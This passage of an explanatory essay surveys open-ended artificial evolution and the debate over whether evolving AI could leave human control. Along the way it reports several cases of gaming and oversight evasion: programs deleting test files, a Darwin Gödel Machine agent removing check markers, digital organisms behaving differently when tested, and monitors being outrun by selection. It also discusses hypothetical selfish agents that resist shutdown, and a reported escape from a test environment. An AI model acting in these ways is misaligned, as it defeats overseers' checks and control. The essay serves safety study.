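*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, which first appeared in December 2025, looked for related effects in small finite systems. Its networks have 100 nodes that switch on or off according to the states of other nodes. The researchers generated 1,000 networks for each level of connectivity and ran them for a million steps. They then changed the rules, for example by adding context-dependent conditions or occasional switches between rule sets, and repeated the runs. They compared the results using Ω, the measure based on repeating cycles.

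When all nodes updated at the same time, switching between sets of rules worked best in sparsely connected networks, and context-dependent conditions worked best in densely connected ones. The advantage of switching almost disappeared when nodes updated at irregular times and varied more in how many connections they had. Random changes each time a node read its rule did poorly throughout, because they destroyed the stable patterns that raise Ω.

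These experiments do not test the undecidability theorem, because a network of 100 nodes has a finite number of states (2^100). The researchers call the mechanisms "undecidability-adjacent". Ω also favours any change that keeps a network moving between long cycles. The study is useful evidence that the type of variation matters, but it does not select for survival or adaptation.

### The cost of rerunning evolution

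Perhaps artificial evolution stops early because researchers cannot afford enough of it. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the cost of repeating the evolution of intelligence in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They assumed about 10^19 insects with 100,000 neurons each, then multiplied by ten to allow for other animals. This gives 10^25 neurons alive at any time. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 calculations per second. Over a billion years, or about 3 × 10^16 seconds, the total is

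10^25 × 10^3 × 3 × 10^16 = 3 × 10^44 calculations.

The estimate depends heavily on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. Shulman and Bostrom's full range was 10^31 to 10^44 calculations per second for a computer that finishes in a year, or about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 calculations in total.

By comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI had used about 5 × 10^26 calculations to train its language model Grok 4, in one of the largest training runs with a published estimate. The low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range is about 600 billion times as much.

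The comparison may overstate how hard the task is. Natural evolution was not directed at producing intelligence, and most of the neurons in the estimate belonged to insects whose descendants never came close to it. A designer could select for intelligence directly, use shorter generations and leave out most of the insects. Systems that use language models also start from human writing, so they do not have to evolve language or programming from nothing.

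But the calculation may also make the task look too easy, because it covers only neurons and leaves out the bodies they controlled and the surroundings they responded to. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a selection effect. Intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, even if it fails to evolve on almost every other planet like it. Repeating Earth's history once might therefore not be enough to produce intelligence again.

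Human intelligence is also a different goal from continuing novelty, and more computing power does not always help with either. Ray's populations stayed at their local optima even with extra time, and Avida's populations did not evolve EQU without rewards for simpler functions, even with extra variants. Computing power may well limit the best designs, but a poor design can stall long before it uses all the computing power available.

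### Differences that tests do not detect

Selection can favour an improvement only if it changes how many copies a variant leaves. A test that leaves out an ability, as Avida's rewards left out most logic functions, does not select for it. A test can also measure the right ability too coarsely. In Sayama's example, a program of length L has fitness 1 − 1/L. Longer programs are always fitter, so there is no best one, but the differences soon become too small to affect selection.

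A program of length 10 has a fitness of 0.9, compared with about 0.909 for one of length 11. If fitness is the chance of passing a test, each program would need roughly 8,000 tests for the gap to be twice its standard error. At lengths 100 and 101, the gap shrinks to about 0.0001, and each program would need about eight million tests. Each tenfold increase in length therefore requires about a thousand times as many tests.

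Natural selection in a machine has the same problem, because chance also affects which programs survive. As a rule of thumb, chance outweighs selection when a program's relative advantage is smaller than one divided by the population size. At length 100, a population would therefore need at least about 10,000 members to favour the longer program reliably.

The same problem arises when agents improve their own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine first tests new agents on 10 tasks. Suppose one agent would solve 50 per cent of tasks in the long run and another 55 per cent. If their results are independent, the weaker agent will score higher on 10 tasks about a third of the time. With 200 tasks, this still happens about one time in seven. A related difficulty is that selection pressure fades in Digital Red Queen.

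Rivals that evolve or harder tasks can make differences visible again, as they did for Hillis's sorting networks. Horiguchi and Sayama suggest that language models could replace a hash function in judging structures of any size. A language model could recognise abilities nobody had written a test for, but it would miss anything it did not understand.

Undetected changes can still spread by chance, and some may later prove useful. This limit therefore applies to reliable improvement, but novelty can continue without improvement.

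### Which limits have the best evidence?

The evaluation limit has the strongest support because it follows from simple arithmetic and affects every system that has to choose between variants, whatever its world or computing power. Better tests can delay the limit, but they require far more resources as the remaining differences shrink.

Simple worlds may also limit novelty, since very different systems stopped producing anything new in them. But simplicity is not the whole explanation, because organisms cannot use possibilities they cannot reach, which may be why Internet Tierra failed.

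Copying errors rank third among these limits. Eigen's formula is reliable under its assumptions, but programmers can lower the error rate or save good programs in an archive, and there is little evidence that errors stop most artificial systems from producing something new.

Computing power is a less important limit than that. There clearly isn't enough of it to simulate all of natural evolution, but estimates of how much would be needed differ by a factor of ten trillion, and nobody knows how much of evolutionary history a better design could skip.

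Any real machine can produce only a finite number of forms, but this limit rarely matters, because even three connected cells allow billions of patterns. Undecidability is the weakest explanation for present failures. The theorem is proven, but it applies to machines with unlimited states, and existing systems stall while almost all of their possible states are still unexplored.

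## Which decisions do humans still make in these systems?

Many of the limits on artificial evolution come from choices that a designer made, such as how rich to make the world or which abilities to test. In any evolving system, someone or something has to decide:

- what the first organisms are
- how variants arise
- which individuals may reproduce
- what the system tests
- what environment the individuals live in
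- how much computing the run may use, and when it stops.

A machine often carries out a decision that a person made. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, picks parents automatically, using a formula its designers wrote. The table therefore shows both who set each rule and what applies it.

| Decision | Tierra | Avida (EQU experiment) | Digital Red Queen | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
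| First organisms | Human-written program | Human-written program | Program by a human or a language model | Human-written agent | Human-written agent |
| Variants | Random errors at human-set rates | Random errors at human-set rates | Language model with a human-written prompt | Agents edit their code, after a fixed step that suggests what to change | Agents edit their code and their way of editing |
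| Reproduction | Programs copy themselves; a human-written rule removes some | Programs copy themselves; human-chosen rewards speed some up | Random draw from an archive with human-chosen axes | Human-written formula | Human-written formula |
| Test | None | Nine human-chosen logic functions | Battles with evolved champions; human-written score | Human-chosen benchmark | Human-chosen tasks and scores |
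| Environment | Human-built memory full of evolving programs | Human-built grid | Human-built game with evolved opponents | Human-chosen tools and language model | Human-chosen tools and language model |
| Computing and stopping | Humans | Humans | Humans | Humans | Humans |

The second row has changed most, from random errors to agents that rewrite their own code. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the first hyperagent simple, with only two tools, so that their design would restrict later versions as little as possible.

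People have more control over what is kept in the later systems than in Tierra, which had no score. They chose the tests for the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents. Digital Red Queen lies in between, because its opponents evolve but Kumar and colleagues wrote the score. None of the five systems leaves both variation and selection to the evolving individuals.

Zong and colleagues describe a possible three-stage path towards such a system. First, agents adapt to one another in a fixed environment. Then the environment adapts too, for example with new tasks. In the third stage, the system can also revise the mechanism of evolution, including what may change, how variants arise and how to evaluate them. Hyperagents have reached part of the third stage without completing the second, because they can change how variants arise while their tasks stay fixed.

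Some of the remaining decisions stay with humans by choice rather than technical necessity. Zhang and colleagues kept the formula for choosing parents fixed to isolate the effect of self-editing, but they also report preliminary experiments in which the system could change the formula. They write that a fully self-referential system should also be able to modify its evaluation. That would be riskier, because an agent could then raise its score by weakening the test. Hyperagents also have no control over their budget. The researchers set the number of iterations, and the meta agent receives the number left.

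### Human knowledge in ASI-Evolve

Even the making of variants has moved to machines only in part, because language models learn from human writing. Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Evolve*, describe a system that makes this human contribution easier to see. It searches for better ways to build AI models by repeating four steps:

1. Draw some earlier designs from its records, and look up related notes in a "cognition base" of human knowledge.
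2. Have a language model write a new program and explain the idea behind it.
3. Run the program through an evaluation that the user has specified.
4. Condense the results into a short report for later rounds.

In one experiment, the system searched for new forms of linear attention, which lets a language model relate the parts of a long text to one another with relatively little computation. Xu and colleagues supplied the baseline, a human design called DeltaNet, and about 150 notes from 100 research papers. In 1,773 rounds, the system found 105 designs that beat DeltaNet in tests on medium-sized models. The researchers then tested five of these designs in larger models.

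The best design from the search averaged 52.01 per cent, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet. This gain of 0.97 points was almost three times the 0.34 points by which Mamba2, also designed by humans, beat DeltaNet. But most of the gain came from the benchmarks that had guided the search, where the new design beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points. On six other benchmarks it gained only 0.25 points, though Mamba2 did slightly worse than DeltaNet on those. The search clearly found a better design by the chosen measure, but the evidence for a general improvement is weaker.

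Xu and colleagues traced 51.7 per cent of all designs to the cognition base and 38.2 per cent to the system's own experience, and classed the other 10.1 per cent as novel. Among the 105 successful designs, they traced 44.8 per cent to experience and classed 6.6 per cent as novel. They infer that the system gradually learns from its own trials, but in a sample this small, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The figures probably understate the human contribution, because the earlier trials may also have started from human ideas, and the language model that proposed the novel designs had already learned from human writing.

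The system could also work without the cognition base. Xu and colleagues removed it in three runs on a simpler problem, fitting 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Progress was slow at first, but the system later improved through trial and error, so the supplied knowledge mainly saved time, at least on this problem.

Humans still set the purpose of ASI-Evolve, since the system needs a user to specify the evaluation. Weixian Xu, the lead author, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that humans always propose the initial purpose and core ideas, and that his team does not pursue "blind evolution" without human guidance. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* quotes the interview. The paper likewise predicts that scientists will become "the definers of problems" while AI does more of the searching. These statements accurately describe how the team used ASI-Evolve,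 but they are not evidence that a machine could never choose its own problem.

### When the score misses the intention

A person can choose the score that a system selects for and still get the wrong result. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand stories of surprises in evolutionary experiments. In many of them, the researchers had told the computer to select for something other than what they wanted.

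#### Creatures that fell over

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. He wanted them to walk or crawl, so he scored them on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Instead, they evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further.

When a stiff tower ten metres tall topples, its centre moves about five metres sideways, which averages half a metre per second over the test. A tower twice as tall scores about twice as much. Selection could therefore raise the score step by step just by favouring taller bodies, while a first, clumsy leg might add nothing. Sims removed this advantage of height by letting the creatures fall before he started measuring.

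#### Networks that ignored their food

Kai Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn which objects were safe to eat. They changed the safe objects at random in every generation so networks could not inherit the answer. Yet some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what their sensors detected.

The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could do well by eating every other object without identifying any of them. The safe objects changed from one generation to the next but the alternation did not, so selection could build that strategy into the inherited network. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

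#### The program that deleted the answers

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving its code. In one experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores but were still broken.

One program in the population had deleted files that the test used. The test gave a perfect score when the files were missing, so every other program benefited too, and selection did not need to favour the one responsible. Evolution had tried enough changes for one of them to damage the test. Similarly, an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine defeated a check by removing the markers the check relied on.

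#### Organisms that behaved differently when tested

Charles Ofria, who also worked on the EQU experiment, was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. His organisms could copy themselves faster by performing tasks. He wanted to prevent such gains in speed so he could study resistance to harmful mutations separately. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

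Copying rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the normal environment. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator.

Ofria's rule removed fast mutants only if they looked fast in the test. Those that looked slow there survived and had more offspring than their rivals, so the rule itself selected for organisms that behaved differently inside and outside the test. The organisms did not need to understand that they were in a test to evolve this difference.

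Ofria next used the same random mixture of inputs in the test as in the normal environment. This helped, but organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of appearing slow in the test. It faced the test only when a mutation occurred, but it could benefit from the extra speed throughout its normal life. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

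#### How much the stories prove

Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often such failures happen. They think a gap between the intended and the actual score is probably the most common source of surprise in their field. The gaps in these stories had very different causes, including a poor measure, a pattern in the data and an unprotected file.

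In all four cases, the researchers could correct the problem once they noticed it. They noticed because the results looked odd or because they examined what had evolved. A less obvious failure might last much longer. Lo and Zhao's theorem about wrong targets implies that a more powerful search would only reach the wrong result sooner.

### Creativity against control

This freedom can also produce solutions that researchers want. Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to find different ways for a simulated six-legged robot to walk. Each cell in the archive represented a different combination of how much time each foot spent on the ground. The team assumed that the cell in which no foot touched the ground would stay empty, but evolution filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. A rule against strange movements would have ruled out this solution.

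Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that creativity and control conflict because designers influence open-ended search only indirectly. They distinguish what the designer hopes for, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. A designer who wants a robot to walk can reward walking, however imperfectly, but one who hopes that a simulated world will produce intelligence may reward only survival and reproduction, guessing that these will lead to it.

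The agents may in turn pursue something other than what the search rewards. Evolution rewarded human ancestors for reproducing, partly through sexual desire, which people can now satisfy while using birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues consider some of this divergence good, because people would have little time for art or justice if they cared only about having as many descendants as possible. Their example shows that a search can produce agents with their own aims, but it gives little reason to expect those aims to suit the designer, since humans are judging the results of evolution by human values.

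Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, make a more formal argument. They adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, so products that are harder to predict always lie ahead. They then define the estimated risk of a future product A as

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t],

where h(A) is the harm it does and M_t is what the observer has learned by time t. A product counts as safe if its risk is below a chosen threshold. One product may pass while a later one exceeds the threshold, so a single test at the start can't certify the whole process.

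This is a good reason to keep testing, but unpredictable products are not necessarily dangerous. The danger depends on what they can affect as well as how new they are. Nobody could predict exactly which obstacle course POET would generate next, but it could generate only obstacle courses for a simulated walker.

Sheth and colleagues also describe a three-way conflict between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two must make the third worse. This holds when review capacity is fixed. If reviewers can check 100 products a day and a system makes 1,000, the designers can slow it down, restrict it to familiar products that need less checking, or release 900 products unchecked. But better tests or more reviewers could allow more speed and novelty without reducing safety, so the conflict is too strong as a general claim.

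ASI-Evolve is a partial counterexample to the idea that human influence always limits creativity. Its cognition base steered the search towards human ideas, which sped up progress on the circle problem without making the final results worse. But researchers already knew very good solutions to that problem, so the result doesn't show whether the same guidance would steer a search away from something entirely new.

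### Safeguards and their weaknesses

The most direct safeguard is to let people inspect what evolves and decide what may reproduce. Ecoffet and colleagues warn that this can require too many resources in a large search, and suggest training a model of human preferences to make some of the choices. Sheth and colleagues propose automatic monitors that need few resources and pass doubtful cases to better monitors or to people.

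Any such monitor also becomes part of selection, as Ofria's test did. Suppose a monitor catches 99 of 100 harmful variants. The one it misses leaves two copies per generation, while each of 900 harmless variants leaves one. If its offspring also evade the monitor, it has 1,024 descendants after ten generations, more than half the population. A monitor that catches 99 per cent of harmful variants in the first generation may therefore give little protection later.

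Another approach is to restrict the search. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes and colleagues suggest borrowing two methods from reinforcement learning: avoiding dangerous actions while exploring, and penalising agents for large effects on their surroundings. Sheth and colleagues add limits on how far a product may differ from known safe behaviour or from the previous product. If only the size of each step is limited, small steps can still add up to a large change. Limiting the total distance from known safe behaviour prevents this, but also rules out distant discoveries that might have been safe. Both limits need a measure of distance that reflects danger, which is hard to write for anything as varied as computer code.

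Fixed rules can prohibit actions, but only those that somebody has thought of. Designers can also keep the search inside a simulation until they have examined the agents it produces. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that these agents may then fail in the real world because the simulation left something out. They propose evolving agents in a rough simulation and testing them in a more accurate one, though they acknowledge that this does not fully reproduce the move from simulation to the real world.

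Sheth and colleagues also suggest overseers that evolve alongside the system they supervise. Such an overseer could respond to new behaviour that a fixed test would miss, but without an archive of past failures it could lose old defences, as Nolfi and Floreano's robots did. People would still have to decide what counts as a failure.

How well any of these safeguards would work depends partly on how predictable open-ended search is, and the evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, while cane toads released in Australia to control pests did great ecological damage without solving the pest problem. Ecoffet and colleagues propose testing predictability directly by running an artificial system for a fixed time, then splitting it into several copies that continue with different random numbers. If the copies develop in similar ways, designers may be able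 to learn which early choices lead to which results. If the copies soon diverge widely, choosing the starting conditions would give designers little control over what evolves.

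## Could evolving AI systems leave human control?

The designers of the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote the rule that determines which agents have offspring, much as a fox breeder chooses which foxes have cubs. Since 2023, philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have argued about whether people will keep this kind of control over AI systems in general. They agree that natural selection can work on software, but disagree about whether it already shapes commercial AI and how much it matters that humans do the selecting.

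### Hendrycks's argument from competition

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition between companies and between militaries selects AI systems, whatever their designers intend. He starts from biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, heredity (which Hendrycks calls retention) and differences in how fast variants spread.

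Hendrycks thinks AI systems easily meet all three conditions. Developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and imitate whatever succeeds. No system has to reproduce itself, because Price's equation only requires each version to resemble the one before. He gives the example of web browsers. Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer for Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread through a competitor.

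He then argues that selection favours selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it tends to do better, and other companies copy it. Companies also drop human checks that take time and rarely find a mistake. After many versions, the most successful agents would be those that deceive people, gather power and avoid being switched off. One careful developer could not prevent this, because less careful rivals would outcompete it.

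Lewontin's conditions guarantee that some traits will spread but do not determine which ones. Selection makes selfishness more common only if more selfish systems leave more copies. Hendrycks argues that they do, using examples from biology, such as lions that kill their rivals' cubs, and a story about future companies that he describes as hypothetical and far from certain. These make the claim plausible, but they do not measure how selfishness affects the spread of real AI systems.

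### Darwinian spaces and domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. They say he shows that AI fits the minimal definition, then predicts traits that usually come from blind selection, in which no intelligent agent picks the winners. They argue that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient.

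To separate these cases, they use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, in which a population's position depends on features that evolving populations have to different degrees. Each feature is one dimension of the space. These include how accurately individuals copy themselves, how smoothly fitness changes from one form to the next, and how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. Typical Darwinian populations have plenty of variation and accurate but imperfect copying, and they change in small steps. Other populations are marginal cases, such as most computer viruses, which copy themselves without varying.

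Boudry and Friederich add that intelligent agents can direct evolution to varying degrees. The table compares four cases on the features that matter most to their argument.

| | Wild animals | Dog breeding | AI development | AI copying itself unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and mating | Mutation and mating | Mostly designers' changes | Errors or deliberate edits, if any |
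| Inheritance | From parents | From parents | From any earlier system, including competitors' | From the copied system, perhaps from others |
| Typical change | Small | Small | Often large | Unknown |
| What decides who reproduces | Survival and mating | Breeders | Developers, customers and regulators | Survival and copying |

The last row matters most to Boudry and Friederich. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if humans control their reproduction, and feral if they escape that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. Domesticated populations can still be dangerous, since people have bred fighting dogs and an army could breed lethal AI. But the breeder chooses which traits spread, so Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect selfishness by default. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems competing and reproducing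 without supervision would be a grave danger.

In their reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich identify a real gap in his argument, but they do not show that humans will stay in control. They suggest that very advanced AI systems would plan their own evolution rather than leave it to blind selection. If so, Hendrycks would be wrong about the mechanism, but people would still have lost control of what evolves.

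### Breeding crops and breeding for ability

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels joined the dispute with *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. To evolve this way, systems must replicate, pass on their differences, and leave more or fewer copies because of those differences. The paper suggests that evolvable AI could become a new major transition in evolution. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), only seven or eight such transitions have occurred in nearly four billion years.

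Müller and colleagues distinguish a breeder scenario, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from open competition. In an ecosystem they expect cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, because these evolved even in worlds as simple as Tierra. They think some current methods, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, are moving towards this scenario. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that humans set the benchmarks that largely decide which of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents reproduce. He is right about selection, although the agents write their own variants.

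Müller and colleagues worry even about the breeder scenario, because AI developers select for cognitive ability, the trait that lets humans control other species. Farmers, by contrast, can select for milk without losing control of the herd, because a cow that gives more milk is no better at escaping from its field. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that domestication made animals easier to control over thousands of years, whereas selection for intelligence would make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping.

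Boudry objects that chess programs have become far better than human players without becoming harder to control, which shows that ability does not automatically bring a desire to dominate. But developers selected those programs only for moves on a board, so they are weak evidence about agents selected for writing code and using computers. The two sides also address different questions, since Müller and colleagues worry that systems will become able to escape, while Boudry doubts that they will have any drive to. Researchers could test both by measuring, across many generations of models, whether the ability to evade controls rises with general ability and whether models evade controls without being asked to.

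Above all, the PNAS team wants humans to keep central control of AI reproduction, and the press release says this control must be "absolute and complete". This is because imperfect control favours whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Müller and colleagues also want regulators to treat variants of a model as genetic material, and to change selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage.

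### Does a market select like a breeder?

Central control is harder because many people already copy and modify AI systems. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up each model, so anyone with suitable computers can run or alter a copy. Boudry quotes the PNAS paper's argument that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if the original company selects for docility, a platform may later select for the ability to attract attention, and criminals for the ability to attack.

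Boudry replies that selection by many people still counts as breeding. Thousands of people produced medieval crops and dog breeds without a central plan, and they bred dogs in many different directions. He thinks varied human preferences make it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish in the same way. A criminal who breeds a harmful system does so on purpose, so the harm comes from a human intention. This distinction between causes is fair, but it is little help to a regulator, who has to deal with the harmful system in either case.

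Competition can also make products safer. Boudry and Friederich point out that airlines became much safer while competing for passengers, partly because a crash damages an airline's reputation and partly because of regulation. They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate, because it has far more uses than an aircraft and is less well understood. Customers may also find an AI failure harder to notice than a plane crash, since an agent that breaks a rule to finish its work may look like a better product.

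The answer depends on detection, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the use of a careful agent grows by 10 per cent every three months. Use of a careless agent would grow by 15 per cent because it takes profitable shortcuts, but customers or regulators detect and withdraw some of its copies. If they withdraw 1 per cent every three months, its use still grows by almost 14 per cent, faster than the careful agent's. If they withdraw more than about 4.3 per cent, the careful agent's use grows faster. Both cases meet Lewontin's conditions, but only the first supports Hendrycks's prediction.

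The most useful evidence would therefore be a comparison of adoption and withdrawal rates between strictly and loosely constrained AI systems of the same price and ability. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has pushed companies to improve alignment, because newer models score better on tests of whether they behave as their developers intend. This is some evidence against Hendrycks, but developers can select for high scores without getting the behaviour they want, as happened when a Darwin Gödel Machine agent removed the markers it was supposed to keep.

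### Why copying alone is not evolution

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point out in *Reply to Boudry* that AI systems have copied themselves in controlled tests. They add that this copying is not yet a consequence of evolution, but that it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible.

Evolution requires inherited differences that affect how many copies survive, so a program that only makes identical copies of itself cannot evolve by selection. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* makes a similar point about self-improvement, which is not replication. A system can rewrite its own code without producing descendants, and therefore without starting a lineage.

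Copying errors are rare in digital systems, but variation could also come from people who modify the copies or from the systems' own edits. The variants would have to survive long enough for selection to act. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have escaped from human care, finds that domestication is not always a one-way process, but that it can leave organisms less able to thrive in the wild. An AI system that depends on expensive computers could be at a similar disadvantage.

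Control does not have to be perfect to reduce the danger substantially. Suppose 1,000 copies of a system are running without supervision, and each leaves an average of 0.8 surviving copies before someone shuts it down. The lineage dies out after making about 4,000 more copies. If one new copy in 10,000 has a heritable change that raises the average above 1, the chance that such a copy appears before the lineage dies out is about 33 per cent. If better defences reduce the average to 0.5, the lineage makes only about 1,000 more copies, and the chance falls to about 10 per cent. But Müller and colleagues are right that any variant able to evade the defences would have a large advantage, and that nobody could count on shutting it down later.

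Boudry accepts this last point, noting in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. To learn who controls copying today, researchers would need to know how many AI systems can obtain computing power without a person's approval, how long unsupervised copies survive, and whether differences between them are passed on to later copies.

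### Can tests catch rare failures?

Most breeders chose animals by their appearance and behaviour, without understanding their genes. Müller and colleagues argue in their reply that people will also have to judge complex AI systems "phenotypically", by what they do. They argue that this limits how well tests can detect rare catastrophic failures.

Testing can miss rare failures. If a system fails badly once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 independent tests have about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. Testers would need about 30,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. If people then use the system a million times, it will fail about 100 times. These figures assume that the tests resemble normal use. If the failure occurs only in situations that the testers never try, more tests of the same kind will not help.

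Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that testing behaviour has risks, but says that all breeding worked this way until recently. He and Friederich had earlier described potatoes that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. Breeders have succeeded without understanding genes, but their record is less reassuring about rare failures in AI, because one bad potato plant harms few people, while millions of users may run the same faulty software.

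Deception would make testing harder still. Boudry argues that a language model's deceptive answers only imitate the human writing it learned from. Deception can help an animal spread its genes, but it does not affect how many copies a deployed model leaves. He also says that companies retrain models that deceive, so deception has been a disadvantage. For deception to evolve by natural selection, deceptive variants would have to leave more descendants than other variants over many generations.

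Charles Ofria's digital organisms evolved to copy themselves slowly in his test and quickly elsewhere, which shows that selection by a human can produce deceptive behaviour without any motive behind it. This weakens Boudry and Friederich's suggestion that explanations of deception have to assume selfishness from the start. It does not show that language models have evolved this way, since Ofria's organisms copied themselves, whereas developers choose which models to release.

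Researchers could plant rare faults in AI systems and ask testers who do not know about them to find as many as possible. If the testers could find faults in the systems' internal workings that they missed when observing behaviour, evaluation would no longer have to rely on behaviour alone. To test the Darwinian account of deception, researchers could follow related models across releases and check whether versions that deceive their testers are more likely to become the basis for later ones.

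### How near is the danger?

In his letter to PNAS, "Domesticated, not feral", Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but called the PNAS team's view of how close it is "overstated". AI systems have always been under human control, and he expects selfish drives to arise only if someone programs them or after thousands of generations of blind selection.

Boudry's estimate may be reasonable for a broad drive to dominate, but it is not a safe estimate of how long harmful behaviour would take to evolve, because simple forms of exploitation can evolve much faster. Parasites appeared in Tierra within a few million instructions, or roughly ten generations, though Ray's design made them easy to evolve. A harmful organism also does not have to be intelligent. The HUN-REN press release gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects,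 and *Robot Evolution* argues that physical robots with only animal-level intelligence could do significant harm.

The PNAS team's evidence that the danger is close is also indirect. Müller and colleagues cite self-copying, the rapid improvement of AI, and the agreement between their own "intuition" and that of Hendrycks. This agreement adds little, because they draw on his argument. A commenter on Boudry's July essay cited an incident that month in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is strong evidence that containment can fail, but it would be evidence of evolution only if inherited differences had led some agents to leave more descendants than others.

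Even if AI systems escaped human control, Boudry expects an arms race that neither side would win permanently. He compares this to computer viruses, which have caused no global catastrophe in decades. But according to his own paper with Friederich, most computer viruses do not vary as they copy themselves, which weakens the comparison because defenders have had little experience of software that evolves by itself. He also notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, but a parasite needs its host, while the HUN-REN press release describes AI systems as competitors for resources that humans also need. Boudry acknowledges that humans drove several large animal species to extinction, though he thinks escaped AI systems would face defenders with AI of their own.

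In the PNAS paper, Müller and colleagues also asked whether the world was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with a very long history of evolution in the wild. Müller and colleagues replied that they meant that people had known how new diseases could reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Neither version of the comparison helps estimate when AI might start to evolve without control.

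The clearest warning would be a group of AI systems that survived for several generations without human support, with inherited differences that changed how fast each system spread. Researchers could look for earlier stages of this in closed simulations and measure how many generations cheating or resistance to shutdown takes to spread.

### What precaution requires

Müller and colleagues think regulators should act without waiting for such a warning. They cite the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society, they say the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome experts consider possible.

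Boudry replies that such precaution ignores the harm that giving up a technology can do. He argues that opposition to nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, and that some countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots even though COVID-19 caused more clots than the vaccine. He accepts that an exception may make sense for catastrophic and irreversible risks, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed. But he doubts that experts in machine learning are also experts on whether machines can have goals.

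The Rio Declaration is more moderate than the PNAS team's use of it, because it applies to cost-effective measures. Planning only for the worst case gives no way to choose between a cheap measure and a very expensive one that reduce the risk equally. A weakness of Boudry's examples is that a country can resume vaccinations after a mistake, but it may not be able to recall software that copies itself and evades removal.

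The two sides are closer in practice than their arguments suggest. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Absolute central control of AI reproduction would go much further and could affect everyone who copies or modifies an open-weight model. To compare the two policies, regulators would need to estimate how much each reduces unsupervised copying, what useful work it prevents, and how many developers would ignore it.

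### Measurable thresholds

The distinction between breeders and ecosystems is hard to enforce unless regulators can tell when a system is moving from one to the other. In July 2026, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, proposed an "evolvability risk assessment" that looks at the whole system around a model. It would check for five properties:

- the ability to replicate or start new instances without human help
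- memories, prompts, tools, code or other features that persist in later versions
- ways to create variation, such as rewriting code or merging models
- selection pressures, such as rewards, market success or the evasion of controls
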